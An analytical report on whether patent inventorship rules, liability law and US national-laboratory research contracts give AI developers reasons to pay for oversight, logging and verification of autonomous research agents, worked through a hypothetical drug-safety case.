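# Do Credit and Liability Rules for AI-Made Discoveries Make Developers Invest in Safety?

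## Research agents, credit and liability: what the question asks

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps with little human direction. Such agents now write mathematical proofs, design proteins, run chemistry experiments and produce software. Credit rules determine who receives recognition for an agent's discovery and the rights that follow, such as a patent or authorship of a paper. Liability rules determine who pays when the discovery, or the agent itself, does harm. It is hard to say whether these rules change how much developers, the companies that build AI systems, spend on supervising and checking research agents, because no known study measures the effect directly.

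In a hypothetical case, a drug company licenses a research agent from an AI developer and uses it to find a molecule that blocks a protein involved in inflammation. Over several weeks, the agent proposes and tests several hundred compounds, using robots to make and measure them. An early test of one compound on liver cells gives an odd reading, which the agent logs and ranks as unimportant. That compound passes clinical trials and becomes a medicine. Two years after it goes on sale, some patients taking it develop liver damage.

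The drug company would expect to own the compound, though its patent depends on whether a human contributed enough to count as the inventor. The patients would most likely sue the drug company, since it sold the medicine, and might add the AI developer to the suit. It is less obvious who would have paid for better checks. As the operator (the organisation that runs the agent for its own research), the drug company could have bought more toxicity tests or had someone read the log. But only the developer could have built the agent to stop and raise an alarm at the liver reading, and the developer may own no share of the medicine and never face a claim from a patient.

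### What a research agent does

The closest real counterpart is a protein-design trial that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2026. According to Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, staff chose 16 target proteins, wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run a design campaign, and supplied a cloud computing account. Claude made every design decision after that. It researched each target, picked the part of the surface to aim for, installed and ran open-source design software, scored the candidates with structure-prediction models, reworked the best ones and delivered 30 ranked designs per target with a record of its decisions. A campaign lasted 24 to 48 hours. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured whether they stuck to their targets; 354 of 1,320 did. (One target clumped together in the tests, and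 the counts leave it out.)

In that trial the agent never received the laboratory results. Other set-ups return them to the agent, so that each round of experiments shapes the next. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project that connected the company's GPT-5.4 model to Maria, a chemistry agent with its own automated laboratory, built by the firm Molecule.one. The system generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Human chemists read the top few and picked four. Maria turned one of these into laboratory instructions, ran 10,080 small reactions over two cycles and returned the data. The system used the results of the first cycle to design the second. People still prepared materials and corrected details, such as ruling out a solvent that they feared would react with some of the chemicals being compared.

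So "little human direction" can mean different amounts of human involvement. At Anthropic, people acted at the start and the end. OpenAI's chemists stepped in throughout, which is why the company calls the work near-autonomous. The difference matters because credit under patent law depends on what the humans contributed, and a court deciding liability may ask what they could have caught.

### What the safety practices consist of, and what they cost

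Oversight means that people or systems review an agent's actions and can stop or correct them. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how this can work. The agent in the paper chooses which chemical samples to run through a measuring instrument. Before a campaign, a researcher approves the objective, the method, the number of measurements and the samples the agent may use. Software checks each request against these limits and refuses any that fail, and the researcher can press an emergency stop at any time. In the real campaign, the software refused 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

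That long silence illustrates the burden of oversight, which is mainly the expert attention it takes, along with the delay while an agent waits for an answer. The design reduces both by asking for approval only once. But about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample, which meant raising the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The software offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database, bypassing the approval process. The change was harmless, but it shows that a company can have an approval system, and cite it in court, even if some decisions bypass it.

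More oversight may not make AI agents much safer. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats AI agents as a case of the principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to do a delegated task as you would wish. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt argues that these may work poorly on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. If so, a rule could persuade a developer to hire more reviewers and still prevent few injuries.

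Logging means keeping records of what an agent was asked, what it did and what it produced. The system that Liu and colleagues built stores conversations, requests and results in order. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a drug-discovery agent that stores each molecule with a record of how the system obtained it. This is useful because a single request can start calculations on a whole collection of molecules without the language model deciding on each one separately. Storage is probably the smallest part of the cost. Somebody has to read the records for them to prevent anything, and they also carry a legal risk. The drug company could use its log to show which chemist had the key idea, but the patients' lawyers could use the same log to show that nobody followed up the liver reading.

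Verification means checking that a result is correct or that a product is safe, and how expensive it is depends heavily on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that mathematicians and programmers can often check a candidate solution at negligible cost, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In Anthropic's trial, the computing budget was $10,000 for a campaign against one target and $50,000 for a campaign against 14, or at most $290,000 over the 21 campaigns. The biotechnology blogger Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, guessed that laboratory testing cost a further $100,000 or more. This outsider's estimate suggests that even the simplest test of a design, whether it binds at all, is a substantial expense compared with the design work. Claude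 needed a day or two, while Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) notes that laboratory validation still takes weeks.

### Correct, safe, well behaved

The word "checking" hides three different jobs, and the rest of the argument depends on keeping them apart.

Checking that a result is correct means testing whether the compound does what the agent reported. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how Google's laboratory agents appeared to have found better molecules for recognising the protein myoglobin, until a control experiment showed that the molecules did not really recognise it. OpenAI's chemists did a similar check when they repeated reactions by hand for 14 pairs of starting materials and saw higher yields in 11. Sometimes the correction comes only after publication. A-Lab, a robotic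 materials laboratory, became known for making 43 new materials, but *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says that, since a correction in *Nature*, nobody should describe that as a settled discovery.

Checking that a product is safe comes later and takes far longer. Anthropic says that designing a protein that binds tightly is just the first step towards a drug. After that come toxicity studies, clinical trials and monitoring after sale. The medicine in the invented case could block its target exactly as the agent predicted and still damage patients' livers.

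Checking that the agent behaved safely means checking whether, during the research, it stayed within its limits, used only permitted tools and reported honestly. In a laboratory, a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard, whereas a false sentence is merely undesirable, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it. Google's system therefore looks for problems such as needle collisions and mismatched containers before it sends an instruction to the robot. Safe behavior doesn't guarantee a correct result. An agent can obey every limit and still carry a small mistake from one step into the next, a risk that Mukherjee (2026) raises for drug companies in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*. An agent that broke its limits can also find a good drug.

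A legal rule may reward one of these jobs without affecting the others. US patent examiners ask whether an invention is new and works as described. They leave the safety of medicines to the drug regulator and have no reason to ask whether an agent stayed within its limits. Injury law, by contrast, gives the drug company a reason to look for liver damage but very little reason to correct an overstated binding strength that hurts nobody.

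### The legal terms

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after the application. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works. Ownership normally starts with inventorship, the legal status of having invented something, and passes to an employer by contract. In the United States, only a human can be an inventor, and inventorship requires conception, which means forming in the mind a definite idea of the complete, working invention.

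A company can also rely on trade secret law, which requires no inventor and protects valuable information for as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not stop a rival from finding the same compound independently. A company that doubts its patent claim may prefer secrecy, which would also give it a reason to keep its logs and failed tests away from outside reviewers.

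Authorship, a looser form of credit, depends more on custom than on law. Shanehsazzadeh's paper lists Claude Science, Anthropic's research software, as an author ahead of its one human author, but that listing creates no patent right.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show what a careful company would have done differently, so evidence of the company's checks matters a great deal. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whatever care it took, so a record of precautions is no defence. Care still saves the party money, but only by preventing the injury.

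A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under US law for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot give its partner money. The contract divides in advance the patent rights to each "subject invention", meaning one that the parties conceive or first get working under the agreement. Research agents are now entering this system. The US Department of Energy (DOE) names AI-driven autonomous laboratories among the challenges of its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, and has a team drafting intellectual-property language for agreements with industry.

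These rules were built for different purposes, and they can reward one company while holding another liable. Ownership of the compound depends on who conceived it and what the contracts say, while liability depends on who sold the medicine, who was careless and whose conduct caused the injury. A university could own the patent and license it without ever selling the medicine, and the AI developer could own nothing but still face a negligence claim over how it built the agent. When the developer is also the operator, as in Anthropic's trial, the same company is more likely to receive the gains and bear the losses, so its incentive to check should be stronger.

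### From a rule to less harm

A credit or liability rule can make research agents safer only if four things happen in turn. The rule has to change what the developer expects to gain or lose, and someone at the developer with influence over budgets has to notice. The developer then has to change a safety practice, meaning its oversight, logging or verification, and that change has to reduce harm.

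A liability rule can fail to change the developer's incentives. Suppose an extra toxicity test costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $50 million injury claim from 2% to 1%. On average, the test saves $500,000 for whoever would pay the claim, so that party should buy it. If the drug company would pay the whole claim, the developer saves nothing, and liability law gives it no reason to improve the agent unless the drug company demands it by contract. A rule can also change what a developer does without improving safety. For example, a patent rule might lead a developer to keep meticulous notes on what its chemists contributed, which wouldn't help patients.

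No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain.

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patent rulings and liability law | Whether a rule changes the expected gain or loss | Whether developers respond |
| CRADAs | Whether a contract changes the stakes or directly requires a safety practice | Whether the parties would have done the same without it |
| Economic models | How a developer that notices the rule would respond, on stated assumptions | Whether real developers fit the assumptions |
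| Experiments and surveys | Whether people notice a rule and take more care | Whether companies act like the participants |
| Records of other industries | Whether a change of rule altered precautions and harm | Whether AI developers resemble those industries |
| Practice of AI developers | Which safety practices exist, and when they began | Why the developers adopted them |
| Insurance, commercial contracts and patent values | Whether the rule has a price that reaches the developer | Whether the price changes what the developer does |

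The hardest part of the question is establishing why developers invest in safety, because they have reasons to check their agents besides credit and liability rules. Regulators require safety tests before a medicine goes on sale, whatever the liability rules. A public failure damages a developer's reputation. Customers can refuse to buy an agent that keeps no records. Anyone doing research wants correct results, since a false lead can waste months of laboratory work.

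Anthropic's trial shows that these other motives can lead a developer to pay for careful testing. The company sent its designs to two independent laboratories and hid which model had produced each one and how highly Claude had ranked it. Wanting results that outsiders would believe is enough to explain the expense. Injury claims can hardly explain it, because nobody was taking these proteins as medicine. OpenAI says it is customary to repeat reactions at normal laboratory scale before publishing in a journal. In that case, the wish to be believed overlaps with the wish for credit, because publication is itself a form of credit. Fear of misuse is another motive. In August 2026, Anthropic was keeping protein design out of general access in its Claude Fable 5 model, citing the danger of bioweapons.

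The rival causes predict different patterns. A developer that cares only about correct results will pay for control experiments and repeat measurements, but has much less reason to pay for years of safety monitoring after a product goes on sale. Regulation should change what the companies it covers do around the date a requirement takes effect. The strongest evidence that liability is the cause would be a rise in product-safety checks after a change in liability law, among developers subject to the new rule but not among similar developers who aren't.

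## Patent rulings and the records they reward

Patent law is the credit rule most likely to affect what companies record, because a patent can depend on those records. In the hypothetical liver drug case, a court may want proof, years later, that a human conceived the compound. Whether this gives anyone a reason to watch the agent more closely depends on what the proof must contain.

The main rulings on AI inventors come from patent applications by Stephen Thaler, an American developer of AI systems. He applied in several countries to patent a food container with a fractal surface and a device for attracting attention. He listed DABUS, an AI system he owned, as the inventor and maintained that he had not conceived either invention himself.

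### The DABUS rulings

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor under the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges followed a Supreme Court ruling that this word ordinarily means a human being. Other parts of the Act fit that reading, since they refer to an inventor as "himself" or "herself" and require inventors to swear that they believe they made the invention. The Patent Office had not disputed Thaler's account of how DABUS worked, so the court did not examine what the machine had actually done. The court also did not decide whether people who invent with an AI system's help can get patents.

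In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court read British law the same way and rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS made him the owner of its inventions, much as the owner of an apple tree owns the apples. The court said that an invention is not a physical thing and that the British Act creates no such right. A company therefore gains no right to patent a research agent's discoveries merely by owning the agent. The court said it was not deciding whether machine-made advances should be patentable, but the law firm Gowling WLG concludes that, under the present Act, nobody can get a patent without a human inventor.

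Thaler did better in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice ruled in *DABUS* (2024). The judges refused to accept a machine as inventor but allowed his fallback, which named him as inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. They held that a person qualifies by making a contribution that significantly influenced the overall success, even if that contribution is not inventive in itself. They left open whether owning the system is enough, or whether the person has to train it, start the search or choose among the results. They also thought that no system yet searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence, so in their view the problem of an invention with no human behind it does not arise. Foley & Lardner's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection* treats AI-generated inventions as patentable in Germany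 if the application names a human inventor.

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) ruled most plainly that existing law does not allow patents on inventions an AI system made autonomously, and that any change is a matter for the legislature. SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation concerned with software law, reports that the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026. The law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2025) notes that the government has begun discussing policy, and that people are still debating how much a human must contribute when AI is used as a tool.

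### How much a person has to contribute

Few companies will follow Thaler in denying that any human was the inventor. Most need to know how much a person must contribute to count as an inventor, a question the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has answered twice.

The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) borrowed a test that courts use to decide which members of a team are joint inventors. Under the Pannu factors, named after a 1998 case, each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or getting it to work. The contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what is already known. The USPTO applied these factors even to one person working alone with an AI system.

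Under this approach, someone who merely gave an AI system a problem might not be an inventor, but someone who worded a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be. Recognising that an output was valuable was not necessarily enough. A person could also qualify by significantly improving the output, or by designing or training the system to solve that specific problem. Owning or overseeing the system was not enough by itself, so a chemist who supervised the agent for weeks and stopped it twice when it went wrong would not have become an inventor by doing so. One of the Office's two worked examples came from drug discovery and concerned a compound for treating cancer, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2024).

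USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of this. The Office reasoned that the Pannu factors divide credit among people and an AI system is not a person, so one person working with AI raises no question of joint inventorship. The factors still apply among people who work together. The Office now classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and asks only whether the person conceived the invention.

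Conception requires the person to have an idea that covers everything the patent claims, in enough detail that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research. A goal or a research plan is not enough.

It is unclear whether the change makes patents easier to get. A complete conception requires more than a significant contribution, so a lone chemist who supplied half of the idea looks worse off. But the Office also says that inventors may use other people's ideas without those people becoming co-inventors, and it applies the same principle to AI. The 2025 guidance does not settle whether a chemist could read a finished structure off the screen, understand it fully and count as having conceived it. If that counts as conception, almost any AI-made compound could have a human inventor.

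Neither document binds a court. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (mid-November 2026), a Chinese-language news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, noted that judges had not yet taken a position on the AI-as-tool approach. Examiners rarely have reason to investigate, because the Office presumes that applicants have named the right inventors. Courts usually look more closely years later, when the owner sues a rival for copying and the rival looks for a way to defeat the patent.

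### Proving who had the idea

US courts require an inventor who has to prove conception to corroborate their own testimony with other evidence, such as a dated notebook page or the account of a colleague who saw the design at the time.

A company could keep every prompt and output from an AI agent's work and still have no proof that a human conceived anything. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026), an analysis for patent lawyers, points out that a prompt shows which problem someone wanted to solve, while an output shows that the system produced something and that a person used it.

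The article recommends that the inventor write a dated statement at the time of the invention, describing the solution and acknowledging what the AI system contributed. If the inventor contributed by choosing among the system's suggestions, the company should also keep the rejected ones and the reasons for rejecting them. Those reasons are the best evidence that the inventor understood why the chosen suggestion worked.

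US law lets a patent owner correct a mistake about the inventors, but only if everyone concerned applies for the correction or, in court, receives notice and a chance to be heard. Two people working for a Chinese company suggested changes to a design by Fortress Iron, a railing company, which left them off two patents. During a lawsuit, Fortress conceded that both were inventors, but it could find only one of them and so could not give the required notice. In April 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that both patents were invalid.

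Fortress Iron had found the missing man by the time it filed its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026). The company argued that he had no rights left to protect, because they had passed to his employer under Chinese law and then to Fortress. It also argued that the ruling gives any past contributor the power to destroy a patent.

No AI system was involved in that case, but patent lawyers saw that it could have implications for AI-made inventions. A person left off a patent may later be found. But if an AI agent conceived the compound, there may be no lawful inventor to add, as the law firm Crowell & Moring argued in an alert republished by Mondaq. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody warned that a patent might be invalid in full if even one of its claims, the numbered statements of what it covers, had no human inventor.

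Patents are still hard to challenge because US law presumes they are valid and requires a challenger to prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. IPWatchdog notes that if the record is too thin to show who conceived an invention, a challenger can't use it to prove that the named inventor didn't.

### When a full record pays, and when it hurts

Because of that burden of proof, a full record can help or harm the company, depending on what it shows. Suppose the patent on the liver drug is worth $300 million, the chance that a rival challenges the named inventors is 10%, and the patent would survive such a challenge 70% of the time with a thin record.

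If a chemist designed the molecule, a full, dated record might raise the patent's chance of survival from 70% to 95%. Keeping the record is then worth $7.5 million on average ($300 million × 10% × 25 percentage points). If the agent designed the molecule, the record would reveal that, and the chance of survival might fall to 20%. Keeping it then costs the company $15 million on average. These figures are made up, but they show that a company may lose money by keeping good records when the agent worked alone, which is when a safety reviewer would most want to see what the agent did.

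Other rules limit how far a company can exploit this. Inventors sign an oath, and a false one can have serious consequences. Applicants must disclose information suggesting that a supposed human contribution came from an AI system, according to a Mondaq summary of the 2024 guidance. Courts can also penalise a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit. But these rules work better against lies and deleted files than against companies that never kept a log. A challenger has to prove specific intent to show that an applicant deceived the Patent Office, and a thin record is not evidence of intent, according to IPWatchdog.

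A company may also exaggerate what its people did. Thaler argued in Japan that if the law refuses patents for machine inventions, more applicants will name humans who invented nothing, and nobody will be entitled to challenge the patents on that ground. The Intellectual Property High Court accepted that these could be problems with the existing law and left them to the legislature. German procedure may have a similar gap. The patent office there generally does not check whether the applicant has named the right inventor, and the remedies the Federal Court of Justice described are for people who believe they are the true inventors.

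In the United States, by contrast, a company accused of copying can raise the issue itself, and Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* advises such companies to seek evidence of AI use. The US rule is therefore the most likely to influence record-keeping, including at foreign companies that want American patents.

Nixon Peabody advises companies to consider trade-secret protection where there is no clear human inventor, 商傳媒 reports. The firm also warns that public AI tools can compromise secrets and leave records that an opponent might obtain. Secrecy would not protect the liver drug for long, because a rival could buy and analyse it. Secrecy is better suited to manufacturing methods and lists of failed compounds, though some of those failures could warn other researchers of a hazard.

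All these incentives act on whoever will own the patent, which is usually the operator. A developer that licenses a general-purpose agent to a drug company gains nothing from the drug company's patent unless their contract gives it a share. The 2024 guidance offered one route to inventorship, for people who train a system to solve a specific problem, but the 2025 guidance does not mention it. The developer's remaining interest is that of a supplier. If customers want dated, searchable records to defend their patents, it can sell them an agent that keeps such records. (Conception matters in another way under contracts with national laboratories, where it helps to decide what counts as a "subject invention".)

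### The compound, with more and less human work

How the rule affects the liver drug depends on what the chemists did. Suppose a chemist drew the molecule, planned a way to make it and used the agent to test whether it worked. Conceiving a chemical compound requires both its structure and a workable method of making it. This chemist had both and used the agent as an instrument. A dated drawing, witnessed by a colleague, would do much to protect the patent, and the company's lawyers would need very little of the agent's log.

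Now suppose the chemist did less. The chemist set detailed requirements, read the agent's 30 best candidates, chose the seventh because its shape should leave a closely related protein unaffected, and asked for one change. A rival could argue that the agent came up with nearly the whole structure first. The company could answer that if the chemist can explain why this candidate works and the others do not, the chemist can describe the invention as precisely as the law requires.

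The company might also rely on a doctrine for unpredictable fields such as chemistry, under which conception of a specific compound may be complete only when an experiment succeeds. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO accepted that someone who conducts a successful experiment with an AI system's output could sometimes be an inventor. This guidance helps the company less if the agent's robots ran the experiment.

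Patent law gives the company the most reason to keep detailed notes in this intermediate case, and those notes could also help patients. If the chemist dropped four candidates because they harmed liver cells, the notes would record this, and the chemist would have had to read the test results to write them. A rule that protects only what a human understood can therefore encourage some human attention. But this incentive ends before the long toxicity studies begin, because more supervision adds nothing to the claim of inventorship once the chemist has a settled idea of the molecule.

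In the original story, the company asked for a molecule that would block the protein, and the agent did the rest. That request states a goal, which falls short of conception under either version of the guidance. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody draws a similar line between asking an AI system for any possible therapy in a large set of cancer gene data and giving it particular patients' data with instructions to find genes that meet set conditions. After the vague request, a person would need to do further creative selection or testing.

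The company might name its head chemist anyway and expect the Office to accept the name. Or its chemists could modify the compound and patent the new version, though a change made just to get a patent doesn't help patients and may require new safety tests. Either way, patent law gives the company little reason to keep a full record of how the agent found the original compound, including the liver reading.

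### Whether the law should recognise machine inventors

Ryan Abbott, who argued Thaler's US appeal, asked the court to accept DABUS as an inventor. Thaler's side argued partly that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage companies to innovate and to disclose what their machines find. The Japanese appeal added an argument about honesty, that an applicant who can name the machine has no need to make up a human inventor.

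The argument from incentives is strongest for medicines. An agent may find a molecule in weeks, but the trials that show whether it is safe take years, and companies often pay for them because they expect a patent. If nobody can own the agent's molecule, perhaps nobody will pay to test it. Credit would then encourage companies to check that the product is safe, whether a chemist or a machine had the idea.

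Recognizing AI systems as inventors might also improve the records. Evidence of what the agent did would support the patent, so a company would have less reason to limit that evidence and might even need it. VK Law argues that if an AI system's contribution could legally amount to conception, failing to name the system as an inventor could be fatal to the patent. Applicants would therefore have to work out exactly what their AI systems had contributed, which would be a burden but also a strong reason to keep a log.

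The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative and held that they could not override the text of the Patent Act in any case. The Patent Office gave a fuller reply in 2024, arguing that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity and that granting them for inventions made without it could keep later human inventors from using knowledge they need. This is a serious worry when an AI agent can propose thousands of molecules and its owner could try to patent many of them.

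The Office also cited a judge's remark in an AI copyright case that non-human actors need no incentive. That is a weaker objection, because the reward would go to the people and companies who build and run the machines. The German judges saw no need for a new rule because they thought an applicant could always identify a human who had contributed. The Japanese court said lawmakers should consider whether a patent on an AI invention should carry the same rights as an ordinary patent.

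Abbott's proposal would not tie the patent to safe behaviour, and neither does present law.

### Whether record-keeping has changed

Lawyers who advise companies have noticed the rule. Morgan Lewis (2025) told applicants to document who designed, trained or prompted the system behind an invention. Crowell & Moring suggests that companies consider auditing their older patents for inventions that involved AI. Nixon Peabody recommends adding a question about AI to the forms staff use to report inventions. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that doubtful inventorship should lower a patent's price. This advice is poor evidence of what companies do, and law firms have a commercial interest in telling clients that they need help.

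The Patent Office received 69 written comments on its 2023 questions about AI and inventorship, and in its 2024 guidance it quoted two that disagreed. The American Intellectual Property Law Association said the core inventive decisions remain with humans. The International Federation of Intellectual Property Attorneys thought AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions where a human had only directed it towards a problem. Both passages are about what AI can do, and neither describes what companies record.

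A ruling that cancelled a valuable patent because an AI agent had done the inventing would put real pressure on developers to keep good records, but there is no sign of one yet. Crowell & Moring, Nixon Peabody, VK Law and IPWatchdog all base their warnings on Fortress Iron, a patent dispute over railings, which suggests that they had no such AI case to cite.

Until March 2013, the United States could award a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied sooner, and dated notebooks could decide who got it. Since then, priority has generally gone to the first inventor to file. If patent law drives record-keeping, inventors should have kept less careful notebooks after the change, but no well-known study has measured whether they did.

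In a reader comment on the IPWatchdog article, Jonas McDavit suggested that the newer system removes much of the need for records but also encourages a rush to file, with less candour and more sloppiness. Both effects would tend to make records worse. Measuring them would require accounting for the spread of electronic notebooks and the records that drug regulators demand.

One example suggests that patent law is not why AI developers keep records. Anthropic openly credited Claude with the design decisions in its protein trial. A company trying to prove that humans conceived the designs would be unlikely to write that. Anthropic more likely wanted to show what its agent could do.

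### Why a patent file makes a poor safety log

A company could follow all of the lawyers' advice and still lack the records that a safety reviewer needs. For the liver drug, only some of the records are useful for both patents and safety review.

| Record | Value in proving a human inventor | Value in checking safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist's dated description of the molecule | High | Low |
| Prompts given to the agent | Some, as background | High: they show what people asked the agent to do |
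| Rejected candidates, with reasons | High | High if the reasons include toxicity |
| Actions that the software blocked | None | High |
| The odd liver-cell reading | None, unless a chemist used it in choosing | High |
| Results from trials and after sale | Usually none | High |

An inventor writes a conception statement to show a human contribution, so it is selective by design. A chemist writing up the liver drug, for example, would have had no reason to mention the odd reading. A safety log is more useful if software fills it automatically, including the steps that embarrass the company or seem unimportant at the time.

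Patent law could make safety logging cheaper. A company that already keeps complete, time-stamped records of its AI agent's work to defend its patents can share those records with safety staff at little extra cost. But defending a patent doesn't require the company to pay anyone to search them for safety problems such as liver damage.

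## What CRADAs with US national laboratories require

Patent law may give a company a reason to record what its chemists did, but it does not require anyone to log what a research agent did, whereas a contract can. A company that does research with a US national laboratory signs an agreement that sets out in advance who will own the results and who will pay if they hurt someone. The same agreement can also require logs, human approval and safety reviews.

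Suppose the drug company in the hypothetical case had used a national laboratory's robots and supercomputer for its search, and the agent had found the same compound and given the same low rank to the liver reading. The company and the laboratory would probably have signed a CRADA or another agreement based on the same law.

### How a CRADA works

Congress created CRADAs in 1986, and the rules are in section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The laboratory's partner may be a company, a university, a foundation or a state government. Both sides can contribute staff and equipment, but only the partner can contribute money. Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories. For agreements at those laboratories, the department has 30 days to approve the agreement, reject it or ask for changes.

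Ownership of an invention depends on whose employee made it. The partner can keep an invention that its employee made alone. If a laboratory employee made all or part of it, the laboratory can license the invention or transfer ownership of it, and must offer the partner an exclusive licence for a field of use that they agree on beforehand. For example, a drug company might get exclusive rights to a compound for treating inflammation, while the laboratory licenses it to someone else for use on crops.

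The government normally keeps a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. Where the laboratory has given its partner ownership or an exclusive licence, the government can also make the partner license the invention to other companies, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that the partner is not meeting. That power might help if the drug company refused to make enough of the medicine, but it gives the government no say over how carefully the company tested it.

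The law also bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets it gets from its partner. Results of the joint work that would have counted as trade secrets had they come from the partner can stay confidential for up to five years, or up to 30 years in fields such as nuclear technology. The liver reading might well qualify. If so, scientists at the laboratory could still notice it, which is more outside scrutiny than in-house research gets, but other researchers could not obtain it through a freedom of information request.

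The Energy Department deals with injuries, which section 3710a does not cover, in its contracts with the organisations that run its laboratories. The standard clause appears in Fermilab's *DEAR 970.5227-3 Technology Transfer Mission* (2024), part of the contract for a physics laboratory near Chicago. It requires the contractor to obtain an indemnity, a promise by the partner to cover the government's and the contractor's losses if a product of the joint work injures someone or damages property. The indemnity applies to products made or sold by the partner or its licensees, except where the contractor was negligent.

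An indemnity like this can change who has a reason to pay for checks. Suppose the toxicity test in the earlier example, which saves an average of $500,000 in claims, costs $300,000 rather than $200,000. If the drug company and the laboratory would each pay half of any claim, the test saves the company only $250,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the company has promised to cover the whole claim, the test saves it $500,000, and it should buy the test. The laboratory then has less to lose, though it could still have to pay if its own carelessness caused the injury. An AI developer that only supplied the agent is not a party to the contract, so its incentives stay the same.

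The standard clause also requires the contractor to keep records of licences and other technology deals, but a duty to log experiments would have to come from elsewhere.

### The Genesis Mission and its templates

The Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI-driven science, gave the Energy Department a chance to write such a duty. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It requires the Secretary of Energy to develop standard agreements, including CRADAs, for working with outside partners. The Secretary must also set clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces, including "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments".

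The order gave the Secretary 240 days to review which laboratories have robots that AI systems can direct, but it set no deadline for the ownership policy. A year later, it is unclear whether the department has issued the policy. The department has published contract templates that settle some of the same questions for individual projects.

Those templates could matter for a lot of research. The first year's awards covered 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) values the mission's partnerships with private organisations at billions of dollars.

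The department posted the current templates on 2 July 2026 as the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). A company working with a national laboratory would sign up to three linked documents:

- The funding agreement is between the company and the department. It covers money, patents, reports and audits. It is an "other transaction", a flexible kind of contract that is neither a grant nor an ordinary purchase.
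- The Bridge Agreement is between the company and the contractor that runs the laboratory. It covers their joint work and cites section 3710a as its legal authority. No money passes between them.
- The Data Use Agreement is also between the company and the laboratory. It covers data, AI models and most of the safety terms.

Under the Bridge Agreement, rights to inventions depend on the contracts that each side already has with the department. The company's funding agreement governs its inventions, and normally lets the company keep them and gives the government a free licence. The laboratory's contract governs the laboratory's inventions, and the company gets the option to negotiate an exclusive licence to them in an agreed field. Each side must tell the other about a subject invention within two months of its inventor reporting it in writing.

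### Ownership of what the AI system produces

The Data Use Agreement has a separate ownership rule for "AI artifacts". The term covers data sets, code, models, prompts, outputs, documentation and test suites. Each party owns the artifacts it develops alone during the project, and the parties jointly own those they develop together.

The template offers three options for owning a fine-tuned model, which is a general model trained further on the project's data. The party that did the further training can own the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or the parties can own them jointly. Under the third option, the laboratory owns the model's architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the specific task.

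This rule might encourage companies to keep better logs than patent law does. A log showing that the agent played a large role can weaken a patent, but to claim an artifact, the company only has to show that it developed the artifact without the laboratory. A complete record of its agent's work would support that claim even if all the good ideas came from the agent. The effect is probably modest, since the parties can avoid most disputes by listing who owns what, and the template suggests an optional register for this.

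The agreement also requires both parties to coordinate, and to comply with its safety and export-control terms, before either distributes an artifact outside the project or makes money from it. This is the closest the templates come to making the rewards of a discovery depend on safe conduct. But one of the optional deployment licences is irrevocable, so if a company holding it skips a safety review, the laboratory may have trouble taking the licence back.

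### What the parties have to log

The "Logs" section of the Data Use Agreement requires the parties to keep "training/evaluation logs, data lineage, and model versioning". Data lineage is a record of where data came from and how it was changed. The records must be good enough to reproduce results and support safety audits.

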